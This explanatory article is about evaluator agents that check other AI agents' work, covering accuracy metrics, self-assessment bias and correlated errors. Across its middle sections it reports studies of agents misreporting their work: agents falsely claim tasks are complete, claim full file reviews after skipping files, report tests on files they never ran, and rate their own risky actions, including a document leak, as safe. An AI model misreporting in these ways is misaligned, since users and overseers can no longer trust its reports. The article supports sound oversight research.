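# Separate evaluator agents: how one AI agent checks another's work, and when the check is worth its cost

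## What an evaluator agent is and how its accuracy is measured

An evaluator agent is an AI agent that judges what another AI agent has produced. It has its own instructions, working material and tools, and it returns a verdict with reasons, which usually go back to the first agent for revision. Developers have used evaluators for work such as building applications and writing sourced research briefs, where a faulty result can look complete. The check takes time and money, and the evaluator makes errors of its own. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic proposed that an evaluator is worth paying for when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Whether this condition holds depends in part on the evaluator's accuracy, which takes at least two numbers to measure.

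### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses one. Software around the model assembles a prompt, the text instructions for the model, and converts it into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model produces new tokens, and the software converts them back into text. This text is either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a closing message.

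A model running in such a cycle is an agent. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs (large language models) autonomously using tools in a loop". The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output, including its instructions, earlier messages and the results of its tool calls. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and passes material between agents when several work together. Two agents can therefore run on the same model and still differ in prompt, context and tools.

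When an agent stops, it leaves a trace and a state. The trace is the record of what it did, including its tool calls and their results. The state is what now exists, such as files, database entries or a running program. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with an agent that books flights. Its trace may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the task has succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

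*FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a website built by a coding agent. A visitor could submit a form and see a success notice, but the site had no database and stored nothing. This fits a wider pattern reported in *VISTA* (2026), which tested 14 coding-agent systems on building applications from visual designs and found that they reproduce a design's appearance more reliably than they implement its functions.

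### One round of work and verdict

A small task might be to build a page where volunteers enter a name and an email address, and to save the entries so an organiser can read them later. The harness adds this request to the context of the generator, the agent that does the work. The generator writes the files, starts the site, perhaps tries the page once, and then reports that the form is ready.

The harness then starts the evaluator in a fresh context that contains the task, the location of the site and a rubric (the written criteria for judging the work). One criterion might be that an entry submitted through the form appears in the database. The evaluator opens the page in a browser, submits a test entry and sees a thank-you notice, but when it queries the database, it finds no new row. It rejects the work, names the criterion that failed and reports what it found. The harness passes this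 feedback to the generator, which ends the round.

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) records a real round of writing and evaluation on Anthropic's platform. A writer agent was asked to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, covering seven topics. It saved a draft after 18 searches and page fetches. The evaluator, running on the same model with the same tools, searched every cited page for the quoted words and found that all six quotations matched. It still rejected the draft because two of the seven topics did not meet the rubric, though a quick reader would probably have passed both. The passage on demand charges, the fees that utilities levy on peak power use, gave no figure. The draft also cited a news article for a charging company's net loss, where the rubric required the company's own filing with the US securities regulator.

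### Self-assessment, fixed tests and text-only judges

In self-assessment, the generator judges its own output, usually in the same session. In the volunteer form example, its context already contains the code it wrote and its own statement that the form works, and nothing requires it to check the database. Putting the rubric in the generator's prompt helps it work toward the criteria, but as Nowicki and Bhat point out, a writer agent given the rubric will still report a pass whenever it believes it has passed, and will not reopen a page it has already cited. A harness can combine self-assessment with an evaluator, as in the March 2026 design, where the generator reviewed its own work before handing it over.

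A fixed test is ordinary code that compares the result with an expectation somebody wrote down beforehand. For example, it could submit an entry and count the rows in a table called "volunteers". Anthropic says such checks are fast, cheap and reproducible, but can fail valid work that departs from the expected pattern. Here the test would catch the form that saves nothing, but it would also fail a good site whose table had another name. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, similarly found that an agent could fail through no fault of its own if a task asked for a script without specifying where to put it and the tests assumed a location. An evaluator agent can look for the entries wherever they are. It can also run fixed tests as one of its tools, though the test alone may be enough when code can completely check a requirement.

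The remaining kind of evaluator is a model that only reads the generator's output as text, perhaps with a rubric, and returns a score or a critique in one step. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes its verdict as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output under judgment and C is any context supplied with it. Nothing outside x and C can affect the verdict. If x contains all the code, a careful reading may reveal that the form never calls a database. If x is only the closing message and a screenshot of the thank-you notice, the model cannot detect the fault. The survey reserves the name Agent-as-a-Judge for evaluators that run their own checks before deciding.

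Tools do not help a judge if they show only what the page displays. A judge that uses only a browser will also see the thank-you notice. So when Lu and colleagues built a test of website-building agents, they counted a visible success only if the database logs confirmed it.

### Origins of the design

This division of labour came into common use under the name "evaluator-optimizer". Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang (December 2024), describes it as one of several workflows, which it defines as systems that follow a path a programmer has fixed in advance. One model call generates a response, another evaluates it and gives feedback, and the two alternate. Schluntz and Zhang recommend this workflow when the evaluation criteria are clear, a person's feedback would demonstrably improve the response, and a model can provide such feedback.

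In the accompanying code, Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), the evaluating call receives its prompt, the original task and the text of the output, and it has no tools. It returns PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL with a comment, and the loop runs until the result is PASS. By the definitions above, this is a text-only judge inside a loop, not an evaluator agent.

The March 2026 version added the missing parts. Anthropic used three agents to build whole applications: a planner that expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator that wrote the software, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program and checked the state of its database. The design was inspired by the generative adversarial network, a machine-learning method from 2014 in which one neural network produces samples, such as pictures of faces, and a second tries to tell them from real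 ones. The two networks are trained against each other.

Anthropic's harness only loosely resembles a generative adversarial network. It trains neither model, so the evaluator influences the generator only through written criticism. The evaluator also has no body of real samples to compare the work against. It uses criteria and, for visual design, a few scored examples. The harness therefore lacks the pressure that makes both halves of an adversarial network improve, and the evaluator's quality depends on the people who set it up.

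### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

An evaluator can err by accepting faulty work or rejecting sound work. Its catch rate, h, is the share of faulty outputs that it rejects, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound outputs that it rejects. The generator's solo reliability, p, is the share of tasks of a given kind that it gets right without an evaluator.

Suppose p = 0.6, so 40 of 100 outputs are faulty, and the evaluator has h = 0.6 and f = 0.1.

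| | Evaluator rejects | Evaluator accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Sound outputs | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The evaluator flags 30 outputs as faulty and is right about 24 of them, or 80%. It accepts the other 70, of which 16 are faulty and 54 are sound. So 77% of the accepted outputs are sound, compared with 60% of all outputs before the check.

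Experimenters usually report these results as precision, recall and F1. If an alarm counts as the positive result, precision is the share of alarms that are right, 24/30 = 0.80. Recall is the share of faults that the evaluator finds, 24/40 = 0.60, the same as h. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.69 here. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, and it does not count the 54 sound outputs that the evaluator correctly passed.

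Precision depends on the generator as well as the evaluator:

precision = h(1 − p) / [h(1 − p) + f·p]

If h and f stay the same and the generator improves until 90 of its 100 outputs are sound, the evaluator catches 6 of the 10 faulty ones and rejects 9 of the 90 sound ones, so its precision falls to 40%. At these rates, false alarms outnumber correct ones once p exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86. This gives Anthropic's condition some support, since on tasks that the generator nearly always gets right, most of the evaluator's rejections will be mistaken even though the evaluator is no worse than before. The support is only partial because the harm from a false alarm depends on what the generator does in response. A new model may also change h and f, because the remaining faults may be harder to find and the evaluator often runs on the new model too.

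Many papers use the opposite convention and count a verdict of success as the positive result. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does so for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A false positive is then a faulty output that the evaluator accepted. Under this convention, the evaluator in the table has a precision of 54/70 = 0.77, a recall of 54/60 = 0.90, an F1 of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 16/40 = 0.40. The change of convention alone raises its F1 from 0.69 to 0.83. In these terms, h is 1 minus the false-positive rate and f is 1 minus the recall.

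Comparing the share of faults caught with the share of sound runs rejected can show a tradeoff that F1 obscures. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, Sun and colleagues report an F1 of 75.5% for their evaluator and 71.4% for a model that judged in a single pass. Their evaluator caught 86% of faults, against 72% for the single-pass model, but it also rejected slightly more sound runs, 29% against 25%. It abstained on 22% of runs, and Sun and colleagues counted each abstention as a rejection, which probably explains some of the rejected sound runs.

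### Where the reference labels come from

None of these figures exists until somebody has established which outputs are really faulty. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, define an evaluator's quality as its agreement with human judges. Besides precision and recall they use Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

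κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The evaluator in the table judges 24 + 54 = 78 of the 100 outputs correctly. An evaluator that rejected 30% of outputs at random would judge 54% correctly, so κ = (0.78 − 0.54) / 0.46 = 0.52. The best evaluator that Rosset and colleagues built reached a κ of about 0.7, which matched the agreement among their human judges.

An evaluator that scores well on one set of outputs may score poorly on another. The evaluator from an earlier project, WebVoyager, agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks in its original validation. On the runs that Rosset and colleagues labelled, its false-positive rate was at least 45%, so its catch rate was at most 55%. Both findings can be right because the runs came from different agents, and because overall agreement can be high despite a poor catch rate when failures are rare. But a reader who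 saw only the 85.3% figure would have expected far fewer missed faults.

People also have to agree on what counts as a fault, because the value of f changes with the standard. In the example that accompanies Anthropic's 2024 code, the task was to write a stack, a simple data structure, with three constant-time operations. The evaluating model called the core algorithm correct but still answered NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT, asking for error handling, type hints and documentation. That rejection is a false alarm if judged by the task alone, but it was right under the evaluator's prompt, which also listed style and best practices and allowed a PASS only if the model had no further suggestions.

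Estimates of solo reliability are prone to a related error, because developers often let a model judge the outputs and count the passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the raw count is misleading. In the notation used here, the expected pass rate is (1 − f)·p + (1 − h)·(1 − p). For the evaluator in the table, this is 0.70, although only 60% of the outputs are sound. With the same evaluator, the pass rate overstates reliability when p is below 0.8 and understates it when p is above 0.8. Developers who know h and f can correct for this with p = (pass rate + h − 1) / (h − f), which here gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. In practice, h and f are also estimates, based on a limited set of labelled cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore calls for every report to include both of the judge's accuracy rates, and warns that when two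 models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can rank the wrong one higher.

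## How agents misjudge their own work

Self-assessment is the easiest check for a developer to add, because the generator already has the task and the work in its context. A second agent would add little if self-assessment were dependable, but researchers have documented three faults. A generator may rate an output more favourably because it produced that output. It may miss an error that it would have corrected in someone else's work. It may also report a task as finished when its own record, or the state it leaves behind, contradicts the report. These faults often occur together, but they have different causes, and a second agent remedies some of them better than others.

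### Leniency towards its own output

Anthropic observed that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person would have found it plainly mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. The agents might have been lenient because the work was theirs, or because language models are generous towards machine-written work in general. To tell which, an experimenter has to keep the output the same and change only whose work it appears to be.

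Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this with three prompt formats in *Self-Attribution Bias*. In the baseline format, the output appears in a new context, inside the user's message, as a proposal from an unnamed source. In the previous-turn format, it appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the output and rates it in one response. They also varied who had really produced the output, so that a patch (a proposed code change) by GPT-5 could appear where Claude's own earlier reply would normally be.

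The experimenters tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ranging from small open-weight models to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on four main tasks. In the first, models had to fix real software issues from the SWE-bench collection and rate the patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The project's tests determined whether the patch was correct. In the second, the experimenters planted comments in the code that encouraged unsafe programming, kept only the patches that had followed them, and asked models to rate each patch's risk and decide whether to approve it. The third used 200 written scenarios of computer use, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In the fourth, an agent handling company email could leak confidential documents.

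AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sound output scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. When models rated their own passing and failing coding patches, AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. For GPT-5, ratings of incorrect patches rose more than ratings of correct ones. With a fixed pass mark, a self-check with inflated ratings like these catches fewer of the faulty patches.

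The size of the shift varied with the model and the task. In one setting, a self-attributing format made a model five times more likely to approve a patch that followed the planted comments. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure of documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format, but 0 when the disclosure was presented as the model's own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget before it rated the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias.

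Khullar and colleagues had each model rate its own patches and those of every other model. The ratings shifted mainly when a model rated its own work. If the baseline format alone caused the shift by inviting harsher marks, it would have appeared in every pairing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the previous-turn format, for example, AUROC stayed at 0.99.

Telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect. In the baseline format, average ratings were typically within half a point of each other whether patches were labelled as the model's own, labelled as another model's or not labelled at all. The bias therefore seems to occur only when the model actually wrote the work and the work appears in the model's own turn. In the computer-use scenarios, however, ratings shifted considerably even though the rating model had not generated the actions. Seven of the ten models also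 became stricter on average when essays about ethical dilemmas, which they had not written either, appeared as their own.

The experiment used short exchanges, so the size of the effect in a session of several hours is unknown. The baseline was the same model in a fresh context, so developers can avoid much of this leniency by running the check in a fresh context, without buying a different model. A developer who tests a self-check on stored examples written by others will overestimate how well it works, because the bias appears mainly when the model judges what it has just produced.

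### From favouring its own text to missing its own faults

Earlier research tested whether models prefer their own text to text from other sources. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one of them the model's own, and asked which was better. All three favoured their own summaries. GPT-4 also identified its own text with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better or worse, the models' preference for it changed roughly in proportion. Swapping the authorship labels reversed the preference of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of the two news collections but made no clear difference on the other.

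Later work narrowed this finding. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a model that wrongly prefers its own answer has failed at that item, so it may be guessing between two answers it cannot assess. As a control, they replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how often the judge voted for that instead. Only the difference between the two rates can be due to authorship. Across 37,448 comparisons, weak judgment on hard items accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In a rerun of the summary experiment, GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries more than its own. Some self-preference remained, mostly in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points.

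Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judge models can favour their own work even when the criteria are objective. They asked the judges whether programs passed each of a set of unit tests, small automatic checks of a program's behaviour, and compared the verdicts with the real results. They then divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own programs on tests they had failed by how often it did so for unrelated models' programs. This ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, but GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate, so its high ratio compares two small error rates. Some of it may also reflect the effect that Roytburg and colleagues described, since the programs GPT-5 gets wrong are probably those whose faults it is least able to detect. However, Pombal and colleagues report that a preference remains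 after controlling for difficulty.

A model may pass its own faulty program because it favours its own work or because it doesn't know enough to see the fault. The fault gets through either way, so the dispute over the cause matters less for deciding whether to add an evaluator than for choosing a remedy. Checking the program in a fresh context can address favouritism by hiding that the model wrote it, but doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

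### Failure to find its own errors

Early papers on self-correction reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of those gains to experimenters using the known correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so models never revised an answer that was already right. With this method, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. Without it, GPT-4 fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell which of their answers were correct.

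Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, repeated the exercise with 29 open-weight models and counted separately the wrong answers that revision repaired and the right answers that it broke. If R is the share of wrong answers repaired, H the share of right answers broken and p the initial accuracy, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − p)·R − p·H

Revision therefore raises accuracy only while p is below R / (R + H). Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, repaired 35% of its wrong answers and broke 5.4% of its right ones, so its threshold was about 0.87. Its initial accuracy was 0.89, so revision made it slightly worse, even though it was more than six times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to break a right one. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on these questions, but for only 10 of 28 on school mathematics. Zhang also found that more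 forceful instructions to switch answers caused more breaks than repairs.

A model that misses its own error may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, designed a test to tell these apart. The same error, such as a wrong sum, appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and the test records how often the model still reaches the right answer. The blind spot is

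1 − (success with the error as its own) / (success with the error as the user's)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so in most of these cases the model had the necessary knowledge. *Cross-Context Review (2026)* builds on this result to argue for review in a fresh session.

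Those errors were planted, though, and many were trivial. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from outside. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing the apparent author helps little with errors that arise naturally. The models probably lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest, and a second agent on the same model would miss these too unless it had better evidence.

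*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) suggests that stronger models correct a smaller share of their own errors because they make fewer but deeper ones. On a set of harder school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors, while the more accurate DeepSeek corrected 16.7%. The hypothesis is plausible, but DeepSeek made only about 30 errors in 500 problems, so its rate is based on about five corrections.

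Agents working on longer tasks also overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the work began tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work, although the differences were not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs brought its estimates closest to the real success rate.

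### Claims of completion that the record contradicts

An agent's final report is often the only part of its work that a user reads. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the environment shows that it has not.

Advani used 9,876 recorded runs of agents from eight model families on tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. False success made up 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. The telecom result is encouraging for outside checks, but it comes from a single domain with 15 cases, and that domain also differed from the others in other ways. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as email and music, false success made up 75.8% of the failed runs in which the agent explicitly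 recorded success or failure.

These figures are shares of failures, not of all runs. In tau2-bench, 616 of the 9,876 runs, about 6%, were false successes. The AppWorld figures suggest that evaluators matter on easy tasks too. False successes made up 88% of the classified failures at the easiest level and 70% at the hardest, so although easy tasks may fail less often, the user is less likely to be told when they do.

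Advani then tested whether another model could detect the false claims. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged tau2-bench runs using five prompts. One prompt included the whole record, one left out the closing message, and one left out everything the agent wrote. The other two asked the judge to work through a checklist or follow the run turn by turn. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, separated false from real successes with an AUROC of 0.64. Adding the full task specification did not help. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only lists of the agent's calls to the apps, the best AUROC was 0.54.

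The judges relied on surface signs. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. On AppWorld, they tended to treat longer action sequences as evidence of success. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on new tau2-bench tasks. When it flagged a tenth of all runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of its flags were wrong, and it lost much of its accuracy when moved between airline and retail tasks.

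This is strong evidence against giving a second model the record and asking whether the task succeeded. It is weaker evidence against evaluator agents, since none of Advani's judges could query the database. The judges were also older models, and later work better shows what a model can achieve by reading alone. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 work reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, an agent said its change would ensure that the database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded every database command. Yang and colleagues then built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the record of the work. It reached an average F1 of 93%,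 about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The checker looked for mismatches between a report and its record, which is easier than working out the state of a database from a conversation.

Agents built on newer models still overstate how much of their work they have completed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and describe the scope of their review. All the files fitted into each model's context, so the agents could have read everything, but in 67.9% of runs they left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed full coverage and another 27.5% did not disclose the gap. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of 100 runs, more than any other model,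 but claimed full coverage in 39 of the remaining 53. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

Admissions of failure are more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In an experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles of work, but 56% of the cycles had brought none. A harness can therefore act on an admission of failure with some confidence, but it needs other evidence before accepting a claim of success.

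### Self-checks that work

The negative results mostly concern models that review an answer without any new information. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works when reliable external feedback is available. A generator that runs a test or fetches a cited page gets such feedback without a second agent. If the volunteer form's generator had queried the database after its trial entry, it would have found the missing row.

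Even without new evidence, review helps when an answer is much easier to check than to find. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. In one, the models had to find values that make a logical formula true, which can be hard, although checking a proposed set of values is easy. Review produced large gains on this task and made right answers wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. The table compares some of these results with the earlier ones.

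| Model and task | Accuracy before review | Accuracy after review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% (two rounds) | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, yes-or-no reading questions | 80.8% | 72.3% | Zhang |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 43.0% | Zhang |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | Stav and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert multiple-choice questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | Stav and colleagues |

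The gain in the last row is small because Gemini broke almost as many answers as it repaired: it repaired answers to 10.6% of the questions and broke answers to 9.3%. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less from a separate review because they already correct themselves while reasoning. Tsui's analysis of training data fits this. Ordinary training examples rarely contain words that mark a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", whereas examples generated by reasoning models contain dozens. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, as better than its predecessor at catching its own mistakes in code.

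A self-check that runs tests can still fail if the generator tests the wrong version or ignores the result. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both trial cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. A judge told Qwen3.6 that none of the citations matched, but one round later the model called its research agent complete and validated. A harness can prevent both failures by running the tests itself on the delivered files and reading the results directly.

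### What remains of the case for a second agent

The case for a separate evaluator is strongest when no test covers a requirement and the generator's own report would otherwise decide whether it was met. Starting the evaluator in a fresh context removes most of the leniency an agent shows toward its own work, even if both agents use the same model. A fresh context helps much less with errors that the model lacks the knowledge to recognize. It helps with false claims of completion only if the evaluator checks them against the record of what the generator did or the current state of the work.

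Smyth and colleagues' results show that a capable model can skip work well within its ability and then report it as done. This also qualifies Anthropic's condition, because it means the difficulty of a task is an incomplete guide to whether its output needs checking. Nor can a developer rely on the generator to judge whether a check is needed, because its confidence may be misplaced.

Anthropic argued for a separate evaluator because its developers found it far easier to make one sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. The separate evaluator was inclined to be generous too, and in early runs it found real problems and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. But pressure to find fault can damage sound answers, as Zhang's forceful prompts show, and an evaluator that rejects more of everything has a higher false-alarm rate as well as a higher catch rate.

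## What makes an evaluator independent

A developer can separate an evaluator from the generator by giving the evaluator a fresh context, a different role and prompt, or a different model. Many harnesses make all three changes at once, but each removes different errors.

Two reviewers are statistically independent if one is no more likely to miss a fault that the other has missed than to miss any other fault. Suppose each misses 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If their misses coincide, both miss the same 40%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between:

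joint misses = m₁m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁))·√(m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates (1 minus each catch rate), and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. For the two reviewers above, the formula gives 0.16 + 0.24ρ.

Gorbett and colleagues measured ρ for pairs of open-weight models judging whether statements were true, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, ρ averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the share of faults that both reviewers miss only from 25% to 22%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but choosing a second reviewer that misses 30% of faults would reduce it to 20%, so a better reviewer can help more than a more different one. In the experiment, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements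 when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

### A fresh context

An evaluator with a fresh context does not read the generator's reasoning or see the work as its own earlier reply. This should reduce self-attribution bias and any tendency to defend decisions already made in the conversation. An evaluator that runs on the same model still has the same knowledge as the generator, so it will miss faults that the model does not recognise.

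*Cross-Context Review*, published in March 2026 and since revised, tested how much reviewing in a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each. For example, a program for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day. The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, and a program matched its findings against the 150 planted errors.

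| Review | What the reviewer had | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Same session | Whole conversation | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Fresh session with request | Original request and artifact | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Second review in same session | Whole conversation and first review | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

Averaged over the runs, the fresh session clearly beat only the second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and that review found slightly more of the errors. The fresh session came first in only one of three runs, where its F1 was 37.2%; in the other two it was 25.0% and 23.7%. The revision excluded one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. With that run included,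 the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review would have been significant.

This evidence supports little beyond the suggestion that a developer who wants the same model to review work twice should probably use a fresh session for the second review. Even that comparison is confounded by language, because the fresh sessions answered in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean. The data do not show that a fresh session beats a single review by the generator, and every condition missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

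Khullar and colleagues found a much larger benefit from a fresh context, but their models rated work, while the reviewers in this experiment listed its faults. The errors in this experiment also came from separate sessions, so the generator had never produced arguments for them. The experiment may therefore understate the benefit of a fresh context when errors come from the generator's own reasoning.

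Asking the same model for further reviews turns up more false positives than real errors. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) compared one review with two by Claude Opus 4.6 on the same artifacts. In the main two-round version, the first reviewer wrote questions, a separate session answered them as the author, and a new reviewer read the artifact together with this exchange. False positives rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per artifact, or 62%. Recall rose from 53% to 61%, although a later paper by Song says it did not improve. (Both recall figures are higher than in the table because this experiment used a matching program better suited to Korean.) The second round produced about nine extra false positives for each new error it found.

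Song suggests that a reviewer under pressure to report something will invent findings once it has listed the faults it can see. Nobody revised the artifacts between rounds, so the result applies to repeated checks of the same work, not to checks of revised work.

### A different role

An evaluator's role and prompt affect what it looks for and how readily it objects. A reviewer told to attack a program may look for faults that a reviewer of its documentation would pass over. Changing the role should therefore prevent some oversights, but it cannot give the model knowledge it lacks.

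*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) includes a small security audit of two C libraries. Three models each reviewed the code as an attacker, as a defender and as an architect. The overlap between two lists of findings, meaning the share of all distinct findings that appeared on both, averaged 23% when one model took two roles and 15% when two models took the same role. Changing either the role or the model produced different findings, but Song did not check whether the findings were real defects, so the low overlap may partly reflect different false alarms.

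Giving an evaluator a new role does little if it can read other agents' conclusions. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a worker, a verifier and a director handled the work in turn. The verifier and director could see the earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them. A prompt can also make an evaluator too critical. In the condition where the model did a second review in the same session, the specified prompt included a warning that something might have been missed and an instruction to focus on parts the model had not yet criticised. This may explain why precision was lower in that condition than in a single review.

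### How often different models err alike

An evaluator that runs on a different model should not share the gaps in knowledge and habits of judgment peculiar to the first model, but it will still share the many that are common to most models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

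The agreement was even stronger on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. The nine judges came from seven families, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

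n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 and ρ = 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

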